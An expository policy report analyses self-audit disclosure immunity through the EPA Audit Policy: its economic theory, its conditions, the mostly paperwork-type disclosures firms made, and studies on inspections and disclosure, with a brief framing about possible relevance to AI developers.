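# Self-audit disclosure immunity: whether it brings safety problems to light, and what it could do for AI developers

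## How self-audit immunity works and what would count as success

Under self-audit disclosure immunity, a regulator promises to waive or reduce the penalty for a violation that a firm finds by checking itself, reports and corrects. The standard example is the Audit Policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1995. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) mentions that the UK Environment Agency and the two US agencies that regulate food safety also encourage firms to report on themselves. The approach is attractive because firms usually know their own operations better than any inspector does. It is much less clear whether the promise brings serious problems to light or mainly trivial ones, and anyone who wants to offer it to developers of AI systems needs to know which.

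### Why a firm may prefer not to look

A large firm can break the law without knowing it. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for stray emissions at four facilities in Texas, a task that produced between 4 and 7 million pieces of data (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2000, *Environmental Self-Auditing*). A visiting inspector is unlikely to find a single faulty valve among so many points. The firm can find it, but only through a self-audit, which is its own systematic check of whether it complies with the law or with safety requirements.

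A self-audit can create evidence against the firm. Auditors write reports that a court can order the firm to hand over, and employees may tell the authorities what they learn. Looking for a problem therefore raises its detection probability, the chance that the regulator or someone else finds it if the firm stays silent. Disclosing the problem may not help the firm either. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed the results, the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the department would never have found without the company's review.

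Pfaff and Sanchirico describe the firm's problem as two separate decisions: whether to investigate, and whether to fix what the investigation finds. A penalty that creates the right incentive for one decision can create the wrong incentive for the other. In the following example, the two detection probabilities come from one of their illustrations and the other figures are invented. A plant has an unnoticed leak that does $300,000 of harm to the neighbours and would cost $200,000 to repair, so it is worth repairing. The fine is $1 million. The regulator has a 30% chance of finding the leak if the firm has investigated, because an investigation leaves traces, and a 15% chance if it has not. A manager who knows about the leak faces an expected fine of $300,000 and will pay for the repair. A manager who has not investigated faces an expected fine of only $150,000, which is less than the cost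 of the repair even before adding the cost of the audit, so the firm does better not to investigate.

Firms have another reason not to audit. Some of the harms an audit uncovers are too expensive to be worth fixing, and for those the audit only makes a fine more likely. Companies and their lawyers complain mostly about this. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that the effect in the leak example also exists, and that both effects lead firms to investigate too little.

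### Immunity and privilege, registration and disclosure

Legislators have offered firms two kinds of protection, often in the same statute. Disclosure immunity protects a firm from penalties for problems it reports and repairs, while an audit privilege keeps its self-audit report out of court or out of the regulator's hands. Suppose a factory's auditors write a memo about a leaking tank. Under a privilege, a neighbour who sues cannot obtain the memo, but the factory pays the full fine if an inspector finds the leak. Under immunity, the factory pays no fine if it tells the regulator about the leak and repairs the tank, but the neighbour may learn of the disclosure and sue. According to an EPA list of August 2001, reproduced in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), five US states had only a privilege, one (Rhode Island) had only immunity, and twenty had both.

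A registration is a notice or enrolment that brings a firm under a scheme's protection without reporting any problem. A disclosure is a report to the authority of a specific violation, incident or hazard. A company that tells its regulator it will audit its warehouse in March has registered. If it writes again in April to say that the warehouse held solvents without a permit, it has disclosed. Counts of participants can obscure this distinction. The EPA announced that by October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed "actual or potential violations" under its policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that this number included cases with no violation and many still under review. The case files they obtained for 1994 to 1999 contained 137 cases with a recorded number of violations.

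Disclosures also vary widely in seriousness. Some report paperwork violations, which are failures to file, register, label or keep records. Others report substantive violations, which themselves cause or threaten harm, such as an illegal emission or a failure to repair an aircraft. This distinction is usually the best guide to danger that the records allow, but it is imperfect, since a missing notice about a large store of toxic chemicals may leave a fire brigade unprepared.

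### What the theory of self-reporting promises

Economists' work on self-reporting grew out of the general study of law enforcement, where the standard problem is that catching offenders costs money. Gary Becker gave the classic answer in 1968, which was to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. Arun Malik (1993) and, independently, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked what happens if offenders can also turn themselves in.

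In Kaplow and Shavell's argument, the authority examines people with some probability and fines the guilty. Someone who has broken the rule confesses if the certain, reduced penalty for confessing is no larger than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of an examination. The authority can therefore set the reduced penalty equal to that expected penalty. Offenders then confess, and nobody has a new reason to break the rule, because offenders still pay the same on average. The authority spends less because it no longer needs to examine those who have confessed.

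In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and the regulator examines one firm in ten at $10,000 per examination. Without self-reporting, the regulator carries out 100 examinations for $1 million. With self-reporting, the 200 offenders report and pay a tenth of the full fine, the regulator examines one in ten of the remaining 800 firms, and the cost falls to $800,000. Firms that dislike risk also gain, since they pay a known sum instead of risking a large one. But reports also cost money to process, which Kaplow and Shavell include in an extension of their model. With the figures above, the saving disappears once handling a payment costs more than about $1,100.

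Full immunity goes further than their scheme by cutting the reduced penalty to zero. If reporting also costs nothing, every firm that knows of a violation will report it, but firms can then break the rule without penalty. This is one reason to attach conditions to immunity, such as prompt repair and a bar on repeat offenders. In 1996, the legal scholar Dana argued against audit immunity mainly for this reason: firms that can count on forgiveness have less incentive to prevent violations. Dana favoured higher fines for violations that outsiders detect.

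Kaplow and Shavell also show that when offences differ in seriousness, the best scheme is for the regulator to examine firms that report nothing most often, firms that confess to a minor offence almost as often, and firms that confess to the worst offence not at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the maximum penalty is $5 million, and that a firm that confesses pays $1 million for a serious violation and $100,000 for a minor one. The regulator should then examine 20% of the firms that report nothing and about 18% of those that report a minor violation. If it examined firms reporting minor violations any less often, a firm with a serious violation could save money by confessing only to a minor one. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise the same worry, that a firm might disclose only its lesser harms in the hope that the regulator will look less hard for the egregious ones.

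Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that firms that report always clean up as far as the benefits justify the cost, whereas silent firms clean up only if the authority catches them. The authority can also threaten silent firms with stiffer penalties at no cost to itself, so it can achieve the same deterrence with fewer inspections. According to Rablen and Samuel's summary of a later paper by Innes, firms also spend less on avoiding detection under self-reporting.

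These results are mostly about cost, and cheaper enforcement does not necessarily mean fewer violations. Rablen and Samuel show that a regulator that weighs all costs and benefits may sensibly choose self-reporting and end up with lower compliance. This happens in markets with few competitors if an inspection costs the same for firms of any size, and in markets with many competitors if the cost grows with the size of the firm. They also quote a 2011 review by Toffel and Short, who judged that the literature's "connection to improving compliance or reducing harm is unclear".

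Most of this work also has a larger gap, because it models an offender that already knows what it has done and only has to decide whether to confess. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge in passing that a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Firms are normally in this position before a self-audit, and Pfaff and Sanchirico start from there. Their solution in principle is to fine firms more if they did not investigate. In the leak example, the regulator would raise the fine for an uninvestigated leak from $1 million to $2 million. The expected cost of not looking would rise from $150,000 to $300,000, so the firm would have reason to investigate and pay $200,000 for the repair, provided the audit costs less than $100,000.

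The incentive to audit here comes from the higher fine for the ignorant firm. If the fine stayed at $1 million and disclosure only earned a discount, a firm that never looks would face the same fine as before. Immunity alone doesn't raise that fine either, but it does help in a case like that of Coors, where the violation is partly in the past and a repair doesn't erase it, because it removes the fear that an audit will lead to penalties for old breaches.

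A regulator can rarely tell which firms investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for signs that it can observe. Disclosure is one, because a firm that has only suspicions can't report anything verifiable. Another is how the violation came to light. If the regulator found it through an internal audit document, the firm had evidently been looking and should pay a lower fine. With the probabilities in their numerical example, the fines that balance the incentives are eight times the harm if no such document turned up and one and a third times the harm if one did (the article has "one-third", but the calculation only works with one and a third). They also propose extra fines for harms that the firm would have fixed had it looked. Neither these extra fines nor the lower fines for violations found through audit documents require the firm to disclose anything.

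### When a firm discloses under full immunity

Suppose a firm has finished its audit and found a violation. Let *F* be the penalty, *q* the detection probability and *c* the cost of preparing the report. Let *K* be the cost of the repair plus the collateral cost, meaning everything that disclosure costs the firm apart from the penalty (lawsuits, lost customers, further inquiries). Assume that the firm bears *K* whether it discloses the violation or the regulator catches it.

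If the firm discloses, immunity cancels the penalty and it pays *c* + *K*. If it stays silent, it pays nothing with probability 1 − *q*, and *F* + *K* with probability *q*, which comes to *q*(*F* + *K*) on average. It discloses when

*c* + *K* ≤ *q*(*F* + *K*),

or, after subtracting *qK* from both sides,

*c* + (1 − *q*)*K* ≤ *qF*.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty that immunity removes. The left-hand side is the cost of the report, plus the share of *K* that the firm could expect to avoid by not reporting. If both *c* and *K* are zero, the condition always holds, which is Kaplow and Shavell's rule with the reduced penalty set to zero. The table applies the condition to two kinds of violation, using invented figures.

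| Violation | *F* | *q* | *K* | *c* | *c* + (1 − *q*)*K* | *qF* | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | $50,000 | 0.2 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Discloses |
| Serious | $5 million | 0.05 | $3 million | $50,000 | $2.9 million | $250,000 | Stays silent |
| Serious, with closer inspection | $5 million | 0.5 | $3 million | $50,000 | $1.55 million | $2.5 million | Discloses |

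Both firms are offered complete forgiveness, but only the one with the missing form accepts it. The regulator can't offer the other firm a larger discount, so it has to change something else. The serious violation becomes worth disclosing once the detection probability passes about 38%, compared with 11% for the paperwork violation. With detection left at 5%, the penalty would have to rise from $5 million to $58 million, or *K* would have to fall from $3 million to about $210,000. Immunity changes none of these quantities. A privilege might lower *K* a little by keeping documents away from plaintiffs, but it does nothing about repairs or customers.

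The result depends on the figures. Some serious violations are easier to detect than minor ones; a burst tank, for example, is easier to notice than a missing form. The inequality predicts that a company will not disclose a violation when detection is unlikely and the collateral and repair costs are large relative to the penalty. How many serious violations meet those conditions will vary by industry.

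Partial immunity makes disclosure even less attractive. Pfaff and Sanchirico consider a regulator that waives only a fraction *x* of the fine, assuming that reports, repairs and lawsuits cost nothing. The firm then discloses when *x* is greater than 1 − *q*, its chance of going undetected, and the size of the fine doesn't affect the decision. When the other costs are included, partial immunity adds the unwaived part of the fine, (1 − *x*)*F*, to the left-hand side of the inequality. The firm with the paperwork violation would then need at least 90% of its fine waived, and the firm with the serious violation would need 81%, even at a detection probability of 0.5.

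This arithmetic leaves out several things, most importantly that the firm can repair the problem and tell nobody. Suppose that $1 million of the serious violation's $3 million is the repair, the rest is lawsuits and lost customers, and the chance of detection after a quiet repair is 5%. The quiet repair then costs $1 million plus 5% of $7 million, or $1.35 million, while disclosure costs $3.05 million. So the closer inspection in the last row of the table may well get the problem fixed without getting it reported. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, disclosure is free and a firm that has made the repair is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so any cost of disclosing would lead it to stay silent.

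The inequality also applies only after the audit, so it cannot show whether the firm would have done the audit in the first place. The paper trail discourages the firm from auditing, but once the audit is done, it raises *q* and so encourages the firm to disclose what it found.

A firm also has to guess *q*, and it may guess too low. Kaplow and Shavell list this as one reason people stay silent in practice, along with discounts that are too small and offenders having good reason to think they won't be found. *K* may depend on how the news comes out. Customers and juries might treat a hazard more harshly if the firm concealed it than if the firm reported it, which would favour disclosure, as would goodwill with the regulator. But managers make the decision, and a manager who fears being personally prosecuted may keep quiet about something the company would do better to report.

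### What would count as success

To judge a scheme, we would want to know four numbers: how many firms entered it, how many disclosed a violation, how many of the disclosures were serious, and how many serious problems existed among the firms that could have disclosed them. Regulators can count the entrants and the disclosures. If the files are open, a reader can sort the disclosures by seriousness. The number of serious problems that exist is usually unknown, which makes the other figures hard to interpret. Ten serious disclosures would be a great success if the industry had twelve serious problems, but would mean the scheme had missed nearly all of them if it had four hundred.

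A low count of serious reports has at least four possible explanations. Firms may have found serious problems and concealed them, or fixed them without reporting them. They may have complied with the law, so that there was little to find. Or they may never have looked, which from outside resembles compliance. Pfaff and Sanchirico had this problem with the EPA's records. They thought it possible, perhaps likely, that many firms audit themselves and never tell the agency. Without the total number of self-audits, they could not say how efficient self-auditing was at finding severe violations.

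How much silent repair matters depends on the scheme's purpose. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a firm that audits itself, fixes what it finds and discloses nothing might well count as a regulatory success. That seems right for a leak at one plant, but less so for a faulty part that other companies have also installed, because those companies get no warning.

Percentages can mislead too. If 5% of 10,000 disclosures are serious, the scheme has brought out 500 serious problems, more than the 300 found by an inspectorate that makes 500 findings of which 60% are serious. The gross count also overstates what the immunity achieved, because the regulator would have found some of the disclosed problems anyway.

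One indirect way to learn about the denominator is to compare what firms disclose with what the regulator's own inspectors find in the same years, as Pfaff and Sanchirico did. If inspectors keep finding illegal emissions while firms keep disclosing missing forms, compliance is a poor explanation for the lack of serious reports. But inspectors look where they expect trouble, so their findings are not a fair sample of all problems. An experiment would be better. In their earlier article, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed that the EPA try different versions of its policy in different regions or industries and compare the results.

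Random inspections of firms that had entered a scheme would be even more direct. An inspector who found an old leak still running, and an internal memo about it, would have found concealment. A new valve and an unreported work order would point to silent repair, while an old valve in good condition would point to compliance. Inspectors would need to be able to recognise the problem, which is difficult at a company with 140,000 points to monitor across four facilities. That difficulty is a reason to rely on self-audits in the first place.

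## The EPA Audit Policy: its conditions and what firms reported

### How the EPA came to the policy

In 1986 the EPA promised not to routinely ask firms for their audit reports, but it did not change penalties. Coors, which Colorado sought to fine over emissions the company had disclosed, said that industry saw the policy as "small comfort". Pfaff and Sanchirico quote this complaint from a law review.

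Firms that had been through similar cases demanded that lawmakers protect them. Oregon passed an audit privilege in 1993, and many other states followed with privileges, immunities or both. Members of Congress introduced similar bills, and the Clinton administration was pressing every federal agency to "reinvent government". The EPA objected to the state laws, arguing that privileges hide evidence from people harmed by violations and that immunity stops states from collecting penalties that fit the offence. It threatened to take away the regulatory authority of states that went too far. The Audit Policy was therefore partly an alternative to the state laws, offering firms reduced penalties on terms the EPA would control.

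The EPA took eighteen months to develop the policy. The head of the agency asked in May 1994 whether firms needed more encouragement to disclose, an interim policy followed in April 1995, and more than 300 organisations sent comments. The interim version gave full credit for any voluntary self-evaluation, and "up to" 75% off for firms that met "most" of the conditions. The final version, the EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), kept full credit for firms with a proper audit or compliance programme and gave a fixed 75% to firms that met all the other conditions. Banks (1996) welcomed it in the subtitle of *EPA's New Enforcement Policy* as "at last, a reliable roadmap". The policy is only guidance, however, so the EPA may depart from it and firms can't enforce it in court.

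The EPA cited a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey as evidence that firms would respond to lower penalties. More than half of the companies that answered said they would audit more in exchange for them. But over 90% of those that already audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did, so the threat of inspection was already producing audits without any promise of immunity. The EPA also searched its criminal docket and found no prosecution over a violation that a firm had discovered in an audit and disclosed. The fear of prosecution may have been exaggerated, although the search covered only criminal cases and Coors had faced civil fines from a state.

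A revision that took effect in May 2000 gave firms 21 days to disclose instead of 10, and made the policy easier to use for companies that had many sites or had just bought one. The policy's basic structure stayed the same.

### What a firm must do and what it still owes

The EPA divides a civil penalty into two parts. The *economic benefit* is what the firm gained by breaking the law, for example by putting off the purchase of pollution equipment. The *gravity* component is everything above that, and is meant as punishment. The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) sets nine conditions for waiving the gravity component:

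1. The firm found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or through a compliance management system, meaning a documented programme for preventing, detecting and correcting violations.
2. The firm found it voluntarily. A violation that turns up in monitoring required by a law, permit, court order or settlement doesn't qualify.
3. The firm tells the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law demands it. The clock starts when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred.
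4. The firm comes forward before anyone else does. It is too late once an agency has begun an inspection or investigation, a citizens' group has announced a lawsuit, an outsider has filed a complaint or an employee has blown the whistle. It is also too late if a regulator is about to find the violation.
5. The firm corrects the violation within 60 days of discovery, certifies this in writing and remedies any harm. If it needs longer, it must tell the EPA before the 60 days are up.
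6. The firm agrees in writing to take steps against a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation has not happened at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the firm's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, could not have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment, and did not breach the terms of an order or settlement.
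9. The firm cooperates and supplies the information that the EPA needs to judge whether the policy applies.

A firm that meets all nine conditions pays no gravity penalty, and one that meets all but the first pays a quarter of that penalty. If a firm meets conditions two to nine, the EPA will also generally not recommend prosecuting it, unless its managers took part in violations, deliberately ignored them or concealed them. This protection does not cover culpable individuals, and the Department of Justice makes the final decision on whether to prosecute.

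Firms must still pay the economic benefit of a violation, although the EPA may waive it if the amount is insignificant. The agency compares this payment to the interest people pay on late taxes, and says that law-abiding competitors would otherwise lose out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a plant saves $300,000 by putting off buying a chimney scrubber, and that the gravity component would be $200,000. If the plant discloses the violation and meets every condition, it owes the $300,000 but not the $200,000. A firm that discloses that it forgot to file a form may owe nothing, because it saved only a few hours of clerical work.

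Two of the conditions deliberately exclude many substantive violations. The eighth excludes some of the most serious. A company that learns its buried tank has poisoned a town's well has something important to disclose, but the policy guarantees it no relief, because forgiving serious harm would weaken the incentive to prevent it. The EPA may still reduce the penalty under its other policies in recognition of good faith.

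By April 2000 the EPA had never used the serious-harm clause to turn down a disclosure, and it stressed that releasing a pollutant doesn't by itself disqualify a firm. The clause may still have affected whether firms disclosed, because a firm's lawyers can read it before deciding, and they can only guess from the words "may have presented" how the EPA will later judge a near miss.

The second condition excludes violations recorded by the continuous monitors that some chimneys must have, and breaches of wastewater limits found through the sampling that permits require. A discount for finding these would reward firms for work they have to do anyway. The exclusion depends only on how the firm discovered the violation, so the policy can still apply to a problem found voluntarily, even when another law requires the firm to report it.

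### What firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999

Pfaff and Sanchirico studied 137 Audit Policy cases, which contained about 3,400 violations. For each case they recorded the law and section the firm violated and assigned a type of violation from the list the EPA uses in ordinary enforcement. For comparison they used the EPA's electronic records of ordinary enforcement in the same years, 1994 to 1999, which covered 17,338 administrative cases (decided within the agency) and 1,053 civil cases (decided in court).

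| | Audit Policy | Administrative | Civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Under the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Under the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Failures to report or notify | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Permit violations | 0.5% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Discharges without a permit | 0.0% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
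| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires firms to tell the authorities which hazardous chemicals they hold. Violations of one section, on notifying authorities about potential risks, made up 58% of violations in the audit files and almost none in the ordinary files. Permit violations and spills together made up 0.7% of violations in the audit files, or about two dozen in six years.

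Many of these disclosures resembled those of the telephone company GTE. In March 1998 an EPA newsletter publicised 600 violations that GTE had disclosed at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, and the other 89 were missing spill-prevention plans for diesel fuel. Ten other telecommunications companies then settled another 1,300 violations, also mostly reporting failures, at more than 400 facilities. If the EPA's total of 2,700 facilities by October 1999 includes all of these, the eleven companies account for about a quarter of it.

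A reporting failure can be more dangerous than a small leak, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines as a rough measure of how serious the EPA thought each violation was. For the audit cases, they used the fine the agency proposed before applying the discount. The average was less than a third of the average in administrative cases. Audit fines were also often lower for violations of the same rule. For failures to submit annual reports on toxic releases, the average was $13,103 in the audit cases and $19,845 in the administrative ones. Of the ten sections that appear most often in the audit files, eight allow such a comparison, and audit fines were lower in six. The exceptions were two reporting rules under the emergency-planning law.

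Gaps in the records don't explain the difference in the types of violation. Many ordinary enforcement cases have no code for the type of violation. If all of these were reporting failures, the reporting share in ordinary enforcement would rise from 17% to about 35%, still far below the 91.5% in audit cases. Counting each battery as a violation doesn't explain the difference either. When Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each record, two categories of reporting failure still made up over 70% of the audit cases.

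The policy also did not bring to light enough violations to make up for their lack of seriousness. The audit files contain about 290 violations that were not failures to report or notify, compared with nearly 14,000 in the ordinary files. Some of the 290 were missing notices about new chemicals, which are also paperwork violations.

### Why the disclosures were mostly paperwork

Industry usually complained that the EPA offered too little. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that this would explain why firms made few disclosures, but not why most of those disclosures were minor. They look for a factor that affects paperwork violations differently from emissions violations, and the economic benefit is a good candidate.

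Under their rule, a firm discloses when the waived share of the fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. The EPA waived 98% of GTE's fine, or $2.38 million, and collected $52,264. GTE would have gained from disclosing even if it had put its chance of being caught at 3%. The plant with the delayed scrubber would have 40% of its fine waived, so it would gain only if it thought its chance of being caught was more than 60%.

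The evidence for this explanation is thin. Besides GTE, Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only seven audit cases. In five, it was 2% of the fine or less, and in the other two it was about one third and two thirds. The explanation predicts this pattern, but all eight firms disclosed, and nobody knows the figures for firms that didn't disclose.

Private lawsuits may have the same effect, since many environmental laws let citizens sue violators. Pfaff and Sanchirico call the law complex and unsettled, but as they read it, a firm that has corrected and disclosed a reporting failure generally doesn't face such a suit, while a firm that discloses illegal emissions may enable its neighbours to sue for the harm. Auditing paperwork may also cost less than auditing emissions, though Pfaff and Sanchirico had no cost data.

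They also suspect that some firms disclose small violations to draw attention away from large ones. EPA staff gave them no clear answer about whether disclosure makes an inspection less likely, and official policy did not provide for this. The EPA's *Audit Policy Interpretive Guidance* (1997) gives the suspicion some support. In it, the agency refused to promise auditing firms fewer inspections but said it "may consider such a facility to be a lower inspection priority" than one not known to be auditing. This could give a firm with something to hide a motive to disclose, but it doesn't show that any firm acted on that motive. To test the suspicion, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that the EPA announce in selected areas that disclosure does not affect inspections, then see whether the disclosures change.

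### Whether the policy could have worked anyway

The comparison with ordinary enforcement has weaknesses, and some of them would make disclosures look minor even under a successful policy.

The policy's exclusions are the most obvious explanation. Violations found through the sampling that permits require don't qualify, so if the EPA learned of many wastewater violations that way, they would be in the ordinary files and not the audit files. Pfaff and Sanchirico don't mention this explanation. It could account for part of the gap in discharges and emissions, but not all of it, because a leaking valve that nobody is required to monitor does qualify.

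The fines are also a biased measure of seriousness. When the EPA sets the gravity component, it considers whether the violator has already moved quickly to fix the problem, which a firm must do to get credit under the Audit Policy. If two firms had identical violations, the one that disclosed would get a lower proposed fine, even before any Audit Policy discount. This weakens the comparison of fines for the same rule, but not the comparison of violation types, because a violation's type doesn't depend on the fine.

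Pfaff and Sanchirico used ordinary enforcement as their benchmark because it shows which violations regulators care about most, but it doesn't show how common each kind of violation is. If 90% of all violations in the country were missing forms, about 90% of the violations reported by firms that audited honestly and disclosed everything would be missing forms too. Nobody has the national figure, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

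Finally, a good audit should find problems early. A missing spill plan is a paperwork violation, but if a spill happens, it becomes part of the evidence in a much more serious case. If audits prevent spills, the files will contain reports of missing plans but few reports of spills.

These objections make it hard to conclude that firms were hiding serious violations. But whatever the reason, the EPA learned about very few, which matters to a regulator who wants to hear about dangerous problems while there is still time to act.

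Minor disclosures can still have value if they free inspectors for bigger cases, but processing them can also take time away from those cases. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the second effect to a prosecutor who must respond to every confession and has less time for serious crimes. They had no budget data to show which effect was larger.

### What the EPA claimed and what it changed

The EPA's evaluation of the policy, published with the 2000 revision, was "very positive". Disclosures had risen in each of the policy's four years. In a survey of firms that had used it, 88% said they would use it again and 84% said they would recommend it. But these firms had chosen to disclose and could expect a discount for it, and their answers can't explain why other firms didn't use the policy. The EPA presented its disclosure totals without sorting them by seriousness.

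Use of the policy kept growing. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports in a summary of the American scheme that about 4,000 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 11,300 facilities by fiscal year 2006. The total in October 1999 was about 670 organisations, so the average increase was nearly 500 a year.

The agency also dealt with several practical obstacles, starting with companies that have many sites. Under the 1997 guidance, a company that found a violation at one site and had reason to suspect the same problem at others had ten days to name all of them. Since 2000, such a company has been able to agree with the EPA in advance on which sites it will audit, what it will look for and when it will finish, and the EPA will ordinarily extend the disclosure deadline to fit. The EPA's *Audit Policies, Guidance and Protocols* lists a May 2001 notice on these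 corporate auditing agreements. The agreements suit a company like GTE, which may have made the same mistake at hundreds of similar sites.

The New Owner policy, which the EPA published on 1 August 2008 as an "interim approach", applies to companies that have recently bought a facility. A buyer has less reason than most firms to avoid looking for violations, because someone else committed the old ones and the buyer may have allowed for repairs in the price. Under the 2000 text, buyers' time to disclose already could not start before the purchase, and earlier violations at the facility did not make them repeat offenders. The 2008 policy added incentives for owners who want what the EPA calls a "clean start".

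One of these incentives is directly relevant to the shortage of emissions cases. New owners get more generous treatment for violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, for example under the Clean Air Act, according to *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation Under the Trump Administration*, a note on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. The second condition excludes these violations for everyone else, but the EPA has partly lifted that exclusion for buyers. This change seems best suited to bringing in substantive violations, but it only helps when a facility changes hands.

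In 2015 the EPA opened eDisclosure, an online portal that automatically processes some of the more routine disclosures. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Unveils Significant Changes to Its Audit Policy Procedures* (2015), a law firm's alert to clients, explains that the portal automates requests for more time and the resolution of some disclosures. Firms must now use it for almost everything except potential criminal violations and disclosures by new owners. The EPA said the portal would save time and resources for the agency and the firms.

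Disclosures rose by 75% in the three years after the launch, according to EPA figures in Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), another law firm's note. Firms were by then submitting about 545 a year through the portal. Over half concerned the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, the law on chemical inventories and notices that had also dominated disclosures in the 1990s. Its continued prevalence is unsurprising, since an online form makes reporting easier but does not reduce the cost of repairs or lawsuits.

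### Disclosures and policy in 2025 and 2026

In fiscal year 2025 the agency received 538 "voluntary disclosures or new owner audit agreements" covering violations at 957 facilities, according to the EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026). This is close to the 2018 total of 545, although the two counts may not cover quite the same things. Because the 2025 total includes agreements to audit, which are closer to registrations than to reports of violations, fewer than 538 firms may have reported a specific violation.

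The text of the policy has not changed since 2000. Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses* reports that the EPA replaced its older guidance in 2021 with a single set of answers to frequent questions. The larger change came on 5 December 2025, when Craig Pritzlaff, then acting head of the EPA's enforcement office, sent staff a memorandum calling for a "compliance first" orientation and directing them to bring firms back into compliance quickly and rely less on long enforcement cases. Fish (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, lists the memorandum's six guiding factors, the first of which is compliance assistance, including more opportunities for self-audits in a "find and fix" approach. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026), written about six months after the memorandum, describes enforcement as still important but no longer the default response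 to a violation.

Law firms treated the memorandum as a reason to disclose. Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026) advised companies in Tennessee to use the Audit Policy while the agency kept this orientation. But a waiver is valuable only if the firm might otherwise have to pay the penalty, and the chance of that may be falling. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an environmental group, counted 16 federal civil lawsuits against polluters for 2025, compared with 67 for 2021, 86 for 2017 and 127 for 2013. It attributes the decline to deliberate policy and to staff losses at the Department of Justice.

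The EPA presents the same period very differently, reporting that it concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years. Both counts can be right, because concluded cases can include old ones and ones that never reached a court. A firm deciding whether to disclose needs to estimate its chance of a new penalty, and for serious violations the lawsuits are probably a better guide to that than the concluded cases.

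If that chance keeps falling, disclosures should fall too, even while the EPA encourages them. Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's rule, a company in GTE's position would keep quiet once it estimated its chance of a penalty at less than about 2%. The 538 disclosures and agreements of fiscal year 2025 can't show whether the memorandum has had this effect, because the year ended in September, more than two months before Pritzlaff sent it.

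## The EPA Audit Policy: who came forward and whether they complied afterwards

In the 2000s, several researchers tested whether the threat of inspections leads firms to disclose, by comparing firms that had used the Audit Policy with firms that hadn't. Some also studied whether firms complied better after disclosing and whether regulators inspected them less often.

### Whether inspections bring firms forward

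*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if inspectors had recently visited them, if they had recently faced an enforcement action, or if they belonged to a narrow group that the EPA had singled out for closer scrutiny. The working-paper version, *Turning Themselves In*, adds that larger facilities were more likely to disclose.

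When the EPA singled out a group, it could combine an offer with a threat. Its letter to small steel mills called disclosure a "unique opportunity" to comply "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills". Toffel and Short quote this letter in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) and conclude from their earlier findings that regulators must spend heavily on enforcement to get firms to police themselves. If they are right, a regulator can't save money by replacing its inspectors with a self-audit scheme, because the inspectors are a large part of why firms use the scheme.

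*Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, Stretesky's final report on an EPA-funded project, came to the opposite conclusion. Stretesky compared 551 companies that had disclosed a violation of one of six federal environmental laws in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that the EPA had caught breaking the same laws in the same two years. The disclosers had been inspected more often, with an average of 0.89 inspections per facility in the previous two years, against 0.37 for the companies the EPA caught. But the disclosers were also much larger, and 58% of them had broken the law on chemical inventories and notices, compared with 8% of the others.

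Once Stretesky controlled for these and other differences, the link between inspections and disclosure disappeared. Each additional inspection per facility multiplied the odds that a company had disclosed a violation, rather than been caught, by 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.16), which is consistent with no effect. Earlier enforcement actions against the company made no detectable difference either.

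Stretesky inferred that spending more on inspections, enforcement or targeted letters would do little to increase self-policing, but his figures on the letters are less discouraging. Companies in industries that the EPA had targeted with letters about the policy had 3.4 times the odds of having disclosed. When he compared companies only with others in the same industry, the ratio fell to 1.8, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.1. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the letters work, and because the EPA targeted whole industries, comparing companies within an industry discards most of the useful variation. Smaller companies seemed to respond to the letters more than large ones, whose lawyers may already have known about the policy.

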